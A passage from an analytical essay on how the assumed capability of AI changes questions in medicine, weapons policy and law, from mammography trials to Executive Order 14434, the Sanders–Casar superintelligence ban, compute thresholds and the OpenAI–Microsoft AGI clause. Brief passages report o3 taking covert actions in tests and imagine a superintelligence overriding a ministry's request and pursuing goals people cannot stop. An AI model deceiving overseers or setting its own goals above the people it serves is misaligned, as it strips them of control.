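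Neither experts on neural networks nor economists with models of AGI have special authority on that question. Extrapolating from long records of past growth doesn't settle it either, since people have been doing that for more than a century. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and based a general law of acceleration on it. He calculated that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

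## How the assumed capability changes the questions asked

The capability level people assume can change the questions they ask, as well as the answers. If a hospital buys software that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, its managers need to know how many cancers the software misses. If the software could do all of a doctor's thinking, they would also have to decide whether a doctor may overrule it. Medical diagnosis is a good example of this shift because researchers have tested today's systems on large numbers of patients, and Dario Amodei has described in detail what far more capable AI might do for medicine.

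### Near-term AI in breast screening

In standard breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial tested a method that requires fewer readings. An AI program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results of a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Radiologists caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with the AI and 73.8 per cent without it. In both groups they correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of the women without cancer. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis, adds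 that the reading workload fell by 44 per cent.

Finding more cancers is useful only if it helps patients, so the trial's main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial aimed to show that AI raised the rate by no more than 20 per cent, and the range of uncertainty, from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, just met that standard. AI support may well have reduced interval cancers, but the trial did not establish this. It also did not measure deaths, or how often screening finds a cancer that would never have caused harm.

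A hospital also has to ask whether the results apply to the program it is buying. This will often be a problem with long trials of software that changes quickly. This trial used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara, began recruiting in 2021 and published its final results in 2026. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1 per cent for version 1.7, but both versions gave it to about 45 per cent of interval cancers.

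Bias is another concern. In MASAI the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities, but the women all came from one national programme, so hospitals elsewhere would have to check whether the result holds for their own patients. Sánchez describes hidden bias in a commercial program in the United States that chose patients for extra help by predicting their health spending. Less money is spent on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, so the program overlooked many Black patients. In a simulation that used a measure of illness instead, the share of Black patients among those chosen rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

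Radiologists may also trust the AI too much. In an experiment with 27 radiologists, wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. The "AI" was a simulation that gave wrong advice in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a real product would, so the experiment shows that the danger exists but not how large it is in practice. Doctors might also lose skill. At four Polish centres, endoscopists working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before AI became routine there and 22.4 per cent afterwards, though other changes over those months could explain the fall.

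Liability is unsettled too. A doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong AI recommendation, or for ignoring a correct one. Sánchez cites a report that people in England have begun to bring negligence claims against the National Health Service over care that may have involved AI.

Nearly all of these questions assume that a radiologist looks at the picture and makes the decision.

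### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei defines "powerful AI" before making predictions. He describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work on a task for weeks by itself. It has no body, but it can direct people and laboratory equipment. Its owners can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

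His predictions cover the five to ten years after such a system arrives. In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. In a January 2026 essay, according to Fortune (2026), he thought it might be one to two years away. On that estimate, the period for his medical predictions would end between about 2032 and 2038. Quoting them as predictions for the ten years after 2024 misstates the period they cover.

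The AI Amodei describes is well above the minimum for human-level AI. One copy outperforms the best specialists, and Genewein and colleagues would probably count millions of fast copies as superintelligence. But a single copy is enough to change the questions about breast screening, because it can do all of a doctor's mental work.

Some questions about present systems no longer apply to more capable ones. Saving radiologists' time no longer matters if a cheap program can read every scan as often as the hospital likes. The AI's suggestions can't mislead a radiologist if no radiologist reads the scan. Accuracy still matters, but the hospital now has to take the AI as the baseline and ask whether a doctor improves on it.

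A small trial that Sánchez reviews suggests that doctors may gain little from access to a system that outperforms them. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without, but GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Nobody tested why the gain was so small, and real patients are harder to assess than written cases.

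If such a gap appeared with real patients, hospitals would need a rule for disagreements between doctors and the AI. Suppose an AI gives the right diagnosis to 95 per cent of patients and a doctor to 80 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. Among 1,000 patients, the AI alone will correctly diagnose 190 and the doctor alone 40. In total, 800 patients get the right diagnosis if the doctor always has the last word, and 950 if the AI does. A doctor's veto would raise the AI's total only if she was right more often than the AI in the cases where she used it. There may be other reasons to keep the veto. For example, a better diagnosis does not determine whether a painful treatment is worth three more months of life, because that depends on what the patient values.

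Licensing is another new question. Regulators cleared the mammography program as a device for one purpose, whereas a doctor's licence covers a wide range of work and depends on exams and good conduct. An AI could sit the exams. But if one doctor loses her licence, her colleagues can treat her patients, while a serious fault in the AI would be present in every copy, so suspending its licence might close every clinic in the country.

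Narrow systems already raise the question of licensing on a small scale. Sánchez describes a program that looks for eye disease without a specialist checking its results. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, it detected 87.2 per cent of cases and met the targets agreed with the US regulator. An AI can make a diagnosis alone without being human-level, but human-level AI would extend the licensing question to the whole of medicine.

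Questions about employment change in the same way. A hospital that saves 44 per cent of its reading time can give radiologists other work. If AI can do that other work too, the hospital has to decide which jobs to keep. Jobs in surgery and nursing would probably last longer than jobs in radiology, because the AI Amodei describes has no body of its own.

### A cure that makes the test unnecessary

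Amodei's main claim is that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He thinks more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few people often make these discoveries, and could often have made them sooner. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He infers that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. His examples include only ideas that worked, though. A cleverer biologist in 1990 would also have had many promising ideas that failed, and testing each one would have taken time.

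He does allow for delays. Experiments on cells and animals take time, so he is very sceptical that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in a single year. He expects clinical trials to take about a year for drugs that work very well, and points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

He thinks cancer cases and deaths could both fall by 95 per cent or more, and notes in support that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. At that rate, the century of ordinary progress he promises would cut death rates by about 87 per cent, and a 95 per cent cut would take nearly 150 years.

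If he is right anyway, breast screening might no longer make sense. With AI support, the Swedish radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and raised about 15 false alarms, just over two for every cancer. If cancer became 95 per cent rarer, equally accurate screening would find about one cancer in every 3,000 women and raise about 47 false alarms for each cancer found. A health service could then reasonably stop routine screening, so it would no longer need to know how much time the software saves.

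### Whether superintelligence has "applications"

An application is a use that people choose for a tool. In the MASAI trial, for example, people decided to look for breast cancer and used a program to help. Amodei says powerful AI would instead be a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and tells people which ones to run, as the head of a laboratory does with graduate students, and that people are wrong to imagine it as a way of analysing data. Someone else could still choose which disease it works on.

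A superintelligence might also be better than people at choosing which problems to work on. Suppose a health ministry asks one for an earlier test for dementia. The system replies that the test would be a poor use of money, and proposes research on ageing that would prevent dementia in everyone now under forty. The ministry might save more years of healthy life by agreeing, but it would abandon people who will develop dementia in the next decade. Even if the system is right about all the medical facts, they don't settle whether abandoning those people is fair.

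If the ministry can refuse the system's proposals and get its dementia test, "application" is still the right word. If the ministry approves every proposal because nobody there can judge them, people are choosing in name only. If the system pursues its own research goals and the ministry cannot stop it, "application" is the wrong word.

Whether an AI system has "applications" depends on who controls it, and greater capability does not settle that. Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* quotes Parson and colleagues, who put the upper limit of medium-term AI at the point where systems become "self-directed or independently volitional". Baum objects that more advanced AI would not necessarily escape human control. A superintelligence that only answered people's questions would still have applications. It would also still have to wait for the results of some trials, because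 they must follow patients as they age.

| Subject | Near-term AI helps a radiologist | Human-level AI does a doctor's mental work | Superintelligence directs medical research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Do radiologists find more cancers with it? | Does a doctor's veto improve its diagnoses? | How can people check findings they could not have reached? |
| Bias | Does it miss more cancers in some groups of women? | Does every copy fail the same patients? | Whose diseases does it study first? |
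| Work | How much reading time does it save? | Which medical jobs remain? | Who still knows enough medicine to question it? |
| Permission | Has anyone tested this version for this task? | Does it need a licence, and who can suspend it? | Should governments let anyone build it? |
| Final say | When should a radiologist ignore it? | May a doctor overrule it, or may it overrule a doctor? | Can people reject its goals as well as its advice? |
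| Liability | Does the doctor, the hospital or the manufacturer pay? | Who pays if no person made the decision? | Could anyone pay for its worst mistakes? |
| Power | Can the hospital change its supplier? | What can the owner demand once a country depends on it? | Who controls it, if anyone does? |

### Weapons that learn to tell soldiers from civilians

Baum's example of autonomous weapons, which use AI to select and fire on targets, shows the same effect. Much of the debate is about whether these weapons can tell enemy soldiers from civilians, and Baum thought medium-term AI might be able to do this.

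If a campaigner opposes autonomous weapons only because they cannot tell civilians from combatants, her argument will no longer apply once they can. It could even become an argument for the weapons, if they came to make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers do. To support a permanent ban, she needs an objection that does not depend on poor performance, for instance that nobody would be responsible for a wrongful killing.

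She should also ask how accurate the weapons would have to be in the places where they would be used. Suppose a weapon classifies 99 per cent of soldiers and 99 per cent of civilians correctly. In a town of 10,000 people, 100 of them soldiers, it would target 99 soldiers and 99 civilians, so half of its targets would be civilians. On a battlefield with hardly any civilians, the same weapon would rarely target a civilian. As with breast screening, the share of false alarms depends on how rare the target is.

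### Questions that remain at every level

Some writers think such comparisons make the levels look more separate than they are. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that it is a mistake to see near-term and long-term issues as disconnected. In their view, people worried about the distant future should attend to current policies and research, which could significantly affect what happens later. People worried about the present could also benefit from the other group's forecasts and plans.

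Questions about accountability and the concentration of power seem most likely to persist at every capability level, and the table partly supports this. The rows for liability and power, among others, have an entry in every column. But if the questions were the same at every level, a good answer at one level should still work at the next.

Some answers about liability apply at more than one level of capability. A law could make the hospital compensate the patient and then let it recover the money from the manufacturer. That would work both for the mammography program and for an AI that made the diagnosis alone. It would fail for a superintelligence that caused more harm than any company or insurer could pay for, so people would need ways to prevent the harm instead.

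The question of power changes sooner. A hospital that dislikes its supplier of mammography software can buy another program or go back to using two radiologists. A country that has stopped training radiologists no longer has the second option, and the owner of the best medical AI can charge it almost any price. The University of Cambridge piece warns that power in the hands of technology companies, together with biased algorithms and unemployment, could lock in much more extreme global inequality. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to act while it still had doctors who could do the work without AI. That supports Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's claim that present policy affects later outcomes, even though the question has changed.

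In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) looks for work that presentists and futurists could both support. He would replace that division with one between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who pursue it for its own sake. Societalists who disagree about dates could still encourage AI researchers to care about social effects, study how to make any AI more beneficial, and support policies with the same aims. He often recommends emphasising near-term AI, because researchers and policymakers are already interested in it.

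*Bridging the gap* proposes an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. For example, a law could require hospitals to record what the AI recommended, what the doctor decided and what happened to the patient. Someone worried about present harm would support the law as a way to detect bias, while someone expecting human-level AI would support it as a way to find out when doctors should overrule the AI. The two would find it harder to agree on how to divide a fixed research budget between breast-screening software and superintelligence.

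### The charge of distraction

This kind of competition is behind the common complaint that attention to future systems distracts people from the harm AI does now. Baum quotes a 2016 newspaper article in which Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, called worry about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", such as discrimination. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

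In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Torben Swoboda and his colleagues reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate while they call for self-regulation, lets AI companies turn the discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI in their proposals.
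2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms of today's AI.
3. Therefore it distracts from dealing with those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) gives some of the best evidence for them. The voluntary commitments that the White House had recently negotiated with leading AI developers covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", not the products the companies were already selling. When Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to Congress, he proposed a licensing scheme that was "not for what these models are capable of today" and, in O'Shaughnessy's account, dismissed questions about privacy and copyright. Talk of superintelligence also moves decisions to security bodies such as the National Security Council, where civil rights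 groups are not represented. O'Shaughnessy accepts that governments could in theory deal with both kinds of risk, but thinks that limited attention, money and political capital often force them to choose.

Other critics are more moderate. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously, but their position paper from the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, argues that extreme positions, whether optimistic or pessimistic, weaken the governance of AI. Optimism can also distract people. Amodei says he had said little about AI's benefits partly because companies that talk about them can seem to be drawing attention away from the downsides.

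Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing down risks. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what one would expect if the argument were right. They also doubt the second premise, because attention to one risk can increase attention to others. They concede that there may be some trade-offs, since removing biased material from training data, for example, might do little to prevent a catastrophe.

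Swoboda and colleagues also say that political leaders do not seem to be proposing burdens on companies that apply only to future capabilities. The White House commitments come close to a counterexample, but the same administration's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses, so its interest in future models did not stop it from acting on present harms. On the whole, Swoboda and colleagues show that the critics have not proved that distraction occurs, which is weaker than showing that it does not.

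### Three experiments on public concern

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants from the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 each from the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 from the United States. The samples were balanced for political ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

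One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI. Other groups read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in one newspaper's style, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be, though not every study used all three measures.

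Reading about extinction mostly did not make people less concerned about problems such as bias and misinformation, contrary to what the argument implies. In the first study, it raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their ratings for immediate harm by 0.18 points. In the third study, the effect on ratings for immediate harm was smaller and no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. Participants consistently thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

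One exception came from the second study, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.051). The third study, which was larger and asked each person to rate every outcome instead of one chosen at random, found no such effect.

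The existential headlines were also a rather weak treatment. On the ten-point scale in the third study, their effect on ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm was not significant after correction either. Five headlines that barely change people's views on extinction are unlikely to change their views on bias, though years of news coverage might have a larger effect.

These experiments also leave out the competition that worries O'Shaughnessy. A participant can give both extinction and bias ten out of ten, but a regulator with ten inspectors has to divide them between breast-screening software and planning for superintelligence. The participants were members of the public, so their ratings do not show how funders spend money or how legislators use their time. The second study also asked about support for AI policies, but people can support a policy without deciding what to fund.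 Hoes put the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Researchers studying the effects on funding or policy would have to estimate what governments and funders would have done if nobody had raised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that organisations working on AI ethics kept their funding as concern about extinction grew, but those organisations might otherwise have received more. The same difficulty affects O'Shaughnessy's best example. If the White House had asked for commitments on existing products, the companies might have agreed or signed nothing.

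## How laws and official documents fix the capability level

The voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated in 2023 covered only models more powerful than the "current industry frontier". Every law or contract about AI has to define which systems it covers. A vague definition does more harm there than in an argument, because it may determine who is fined or imprisoned.

Drafters can describe what a system can do, such as exceed human performance in most fields. They can set a *computing threshold*, which covers any model trained with more than a given amount of calculation. Or they can compare a system with the best models of the day, as the White House did. With any of these methods, readers may learn little from the category's name about what it covers. In September 2026, two members of Congress put forward one official definition of "superintelligence" and President Donald Trump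 put forward another, within a week of each other, and the two definitions have very little in common.

### Executive Order 14434

On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. Agencies need not change old regulations or contracts. Trump had announced the idea a week earlier at the United Nations. He disliked the word "artificial" because it "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

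Section 3 of the order, in the full text that Hindustan Times printed, gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. The new term is therefore not limited to the most capable systems, although the order's opening section says that today's frontier systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence".

That meaning comes from the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), a chapter that Congress enacted in January 2021. It defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people have set. Such a system takes in information about its environment, turns it into a model by automated analysis, and uses the model to work out options. The definition sets no minimum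 level of ability. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), used the same definition under the old name. Trump's order therefore gives the same category a new name.

The order has little immediate effect on most companies. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that it changes no statute, places no obligations on private parties and has no penalty. Trump later said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what public companies tell investors, would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that a binding rule would probably need a formal process in which the commission weighs the costs, and that opponents could challenge the rule as compelled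 speech. If the commission also adopted the order's definition, a company could truthfully tell investors that its email service uses super intelligence.

The order also started work on a new definition. It required the president's science adviser to send the president proposed legislative language within 60 days, by 28 November 2026, reflecting the capabilities praised in the order's opening section. The White House does not appear to have published a proposal. As Arnold & Porter note, the order does not require publication, so the adviser could have met the deadline without the public knowing.

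Only Congress can change the statutory definition, but a change could matter much more than the new name. Suppose a law that uses the current definition requires agencies to check their AI for bias. If Congress limited the definition to frontier systems, the law would no longer cover a simple program that ranks applicants for housing, even if that program was biased.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

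Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar use "superintelligence" in a sense close to its usual meaning in research. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes. They introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

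The sponsors' definition changed between the two dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary for the announcement, included any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range of domains", or that someone could easily modify to do so. By most definitions, that would ban human-level AI as well as superintelligence.

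The press release of 23 September, republished in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the text of the bill sets the same standard but refers to "domains or tasks". Unlike the first summary, then, the bill does not cover systems that only match people.

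Dropping "match" probably matters less than replacing "a broad range" with "most". AI ability is uneven, so few systems will exactly match people in many fields at once. But 200 of 1,000 domains might count as a broad range, while "most" would require at least 501.

Under both versions, a system can alternatively qualify if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This test doesn't require breadth, so a program that could only design deadly viruses might meet it. The first summary gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as one way of disempowering humanity. The later release still includes overthrowing the government but leaves out "undermining", which might have covered a program that floods an election with false stories.

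Neither version specifies which humans a system has to exceed. Forecasters can tolerate that ambiguity, but it is a serious problem in a criminal law, because American courts can strike down such a law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. The sponsors could remove the ambiguity by naming a comparison group, such as the median professional in each field, and a set of tests.

An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, used a similar description with more conditions. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, it would have the government assess systems that can operate by themselves for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. A system that equalled people but could not run unaided would fall outside that description. The main consequence of meeting it would be a government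 evaluation, so misclassifying a system would do less harm than under a ban.

The Sanders and Casar bill also has a category of "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call includes the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify one's own functions. Casar said the bill would ban systems that display these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. OpenAI's o3 occasionally took covert actions in tests even after researchers had trained it not to, so a literal ban on systems that can deceive people would cover a model that was already old by 2026, and perhaps most chatbots.

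The bill (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) is unlikely to become law soon. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives it "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress, and neither chamber has passed it. If both chambers don't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

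### A spam filter, GPT-6 Astra and a system beyond all experts

Under the executive order, an ordinary spam filter counts as Super Intelligence. People give it the objective of keeping junk out of the inbox. It builds a model from messages that users have marked as junk, predicts whether a new message is similar, and if so moves it to another folder. An older kind of filter, which blocks any message containing words from a manually entered list, might not qualify, because it builds no model by automated analysis. Neither filter comes close to meeting the bill's definition.

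GPT-6 Astra is Super Intelligence under the order too, but its status under the bill is debatable. Astra knows more mathematics, programming and law than the median adult, so a prosecutor who used that comparison might persuade a court that it exceeds human performance in most domains. The defence could reply that Astra forgets what it learned in one task when it starts the next, or compare it with the best specialist in each field, whom it often fails to match.

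The prosecutor's case would have been easier to prove under the summary of 3 September. It required only a broad range of domains, and it counted abilities that a system would have after an easy modification. Astra's score on ARC Prize's puzzle games rose sharply with a different harness. If that counts as an easy modification, Astra has to be judged by the higher score.

A hypothetical system that outperformed every expert at everything would fall under both texts. Agencies would have to call it Super Intelligence, and its developers could go to prison for building it.

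The results differ because the order and the bill use the word for different purposes. Trump wanted a more attractive name for the whole technology, so he gave the word the broadest definition available, while Sanders and Casar described a capability level because they wanted to stop one kind of system. If the bill passed while the order was still in force, an agency that followed both would have to use "Super Intelligence" for the whole technology, which would be legal in general, and "Artificial Superintelligence" for the systems the bill makes a crime.

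The two meanings have already confused the public argument. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence," and suggests he did not know that the word had a specific meaning. Casar replied that Trump wanted to encourage superintelligence even though experts thought it could kill countless people. Casar may have read more into the remark than Trump intended. But Trump used the word broadly enough to include the systems Casar fears and made no exception for them, so Casar's reply does not depend entirely on a misunderstanding.

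### What a computing threshold measures

Unlike the bill's permanent ban, which depends on a system's abilities, its temporary pause depends on the amount of computing used to train the system. Stan reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, and would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

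One advantage of a computing threshold is that developers can work out in advance whether a model will cross it. They can test a model's abilities only once it exists, so by the time a test shows that a system is superintelligent, someone has already broken any law against building it.

An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would need about 317 years to perform 10<sup>25</sup>, but ten thousand such chips working at full speed would finish in under twelve days. For a typical language model, the total is roughly

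*C* = 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of adjustable numbers, or *parameters*, in the model and *D* is the number of words and word fragments in its training text. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a fragment and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it.

LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed Jones and Bergen's Turing test, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion fragments of text and released it in July 2024. The formula gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the model would count as "advanced" under the pause. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models above 10<sup>25</sup>.

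The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, uses the same number as the Sanders and Casar bill in the United States but attaches different consequences to it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can go on developing and selling the model while it does this, whereas the Sanders and Casar bill would halt the project.

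In Europe, the number also creates only a presumption. The developer can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold. The Act's underlying test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced current general-purpose models.

California set a threshold ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Biden's 2023 executive order used the same threshold for reports to the federal government, until Trump revoked the order in January 2025. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a start-up and a large company could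 train identical models and have different obligations.

| Legal text | Spam filter | GPT-6 Astra | System beyond all experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434 (name only) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Sponsors' summary of 3 September (ban) | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| Bill of 23 September (ban) | Not covered | Depends which people it must exceed | Covered |
| Bill of 23 September (pause at 10<sup>25</sup>) | Not covered | Almost certainly covered | Covered if training took enough computing |
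| EU AI Act (duties for systemic risk) | Not covered | Almost certainly covered | Covered, by computing or by a Commission decision |
| SB 53 (duties above 10<sup>26</sup>) | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered if training took enough computing |

Astra's entries under the computing thresholds are inferences from a trend. The computing that a leading developer can afford grows about 3.75-fold a year, based on Genewein and colleagues' figures for hardware prices and spending. At that rate, a successor to Meta's model would have taken roughly 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations by September 2026.

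### How a threshold ages

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. Computing is growing 3.75-fold a year, so developers reach California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations only about 21 months after they reach 10<sup>25</sup>. A rule that lawmakers wrote for a handful of leading companies can soon apply to dozens of ordinary ones.

The same threshold also misses a growing number of capable models, because algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> two years later. Suppose lawmakers chose 10<sup>25</sup> because models trained with that much computing could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. By 2026 a company could train an equally dangerous model with a ninth of the computing, and the threshold would not apply to it. A company that used 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>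 operations to train a poor translation model would still have to comply.

Training also determines only part of a model's ability. With the standard harness, Astra did much better on ARC Prize's games when it reasoned more before each move, although the total computing used to train it was the same. A threshold based on training doesn't count any ability that users gain by using more computing afterwards.

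These are good reasons to revise a threshold regularly, but not to abandon it. Regulators can use it as a first filter to choose, with little effort, which models to test, and the tests can then establish what those models can do. Europe's law suits this use fairly well, since the Commission can change the number without new legislation and can correct individual cases. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. A computing threshold is a much worse basis for a permanent ban, because an efficient superintelligence might stay below it.

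### The Bletchley Declaration

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit on AI safety in England. The declaration describes frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models, and narrow systems with harmful abilities, that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It doesn't set a numerical threshold or compare these systems with people.

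A relative definition doesn't need a new number whenever training becomes cheaper, but its meaning depends on which date "today's" refers to. If it refers to November 2023, the standard is roughly GPT-4, and many models now meet it, including some that people can run on their own computers. If it refers to the date of reading, the standard in late 2026 is closer to Astra, and GPT-4 is no longer a frontier model.

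A moving definition, which covers whichever models are best at the time, suits a government that wants early warning of new abilities. It works less well for protecting people from dangerous models, because a model does not become safer when a rival overtakes it. If the second-best model can break into a hospital's computers, the hospital needs protection from it as much as from the best. Under a moving definition, some model also always counts as the frontier, even in a year when the best models are harmless.

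The declaration has no legal force, so its signatories could leave the date unclear with little consequence, but a law with fines would need to specify it.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and the AGI clause

For several years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and gained the right to commercialise some of its "pre-AGI" technology. Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI, as its charter defines it.

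This arrangement let one company make a decision, based on a vague definition, that could cost the other a large amount of money. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test in 2023. Under that test, AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

Profits are easier to check than general intelligence, but they measure something else. A mediocre assistant might eventually earn $100 billion if it were very popular. A system that could do every job in the economy might earn nothing if the government banned its sale, though lawyers could dispute whether it was still "capable of generating" the profits.

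In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that if OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim before OpenAI could stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. OpenAI could no longer decide this alone, but the announcement gave no new definition of AGI for the experts to apply. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032 whether or not AGI came first.

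A further agreement in April 2026 removed the link between AGI and the payments. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of its technological progress. In September 2026, Brockman said he thought AGI was here, but this did not change what OpenAI owed. Before the April agreement, the payments could have ended if the panel had agreed with him.

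## Whether a debate needs an agreed scope

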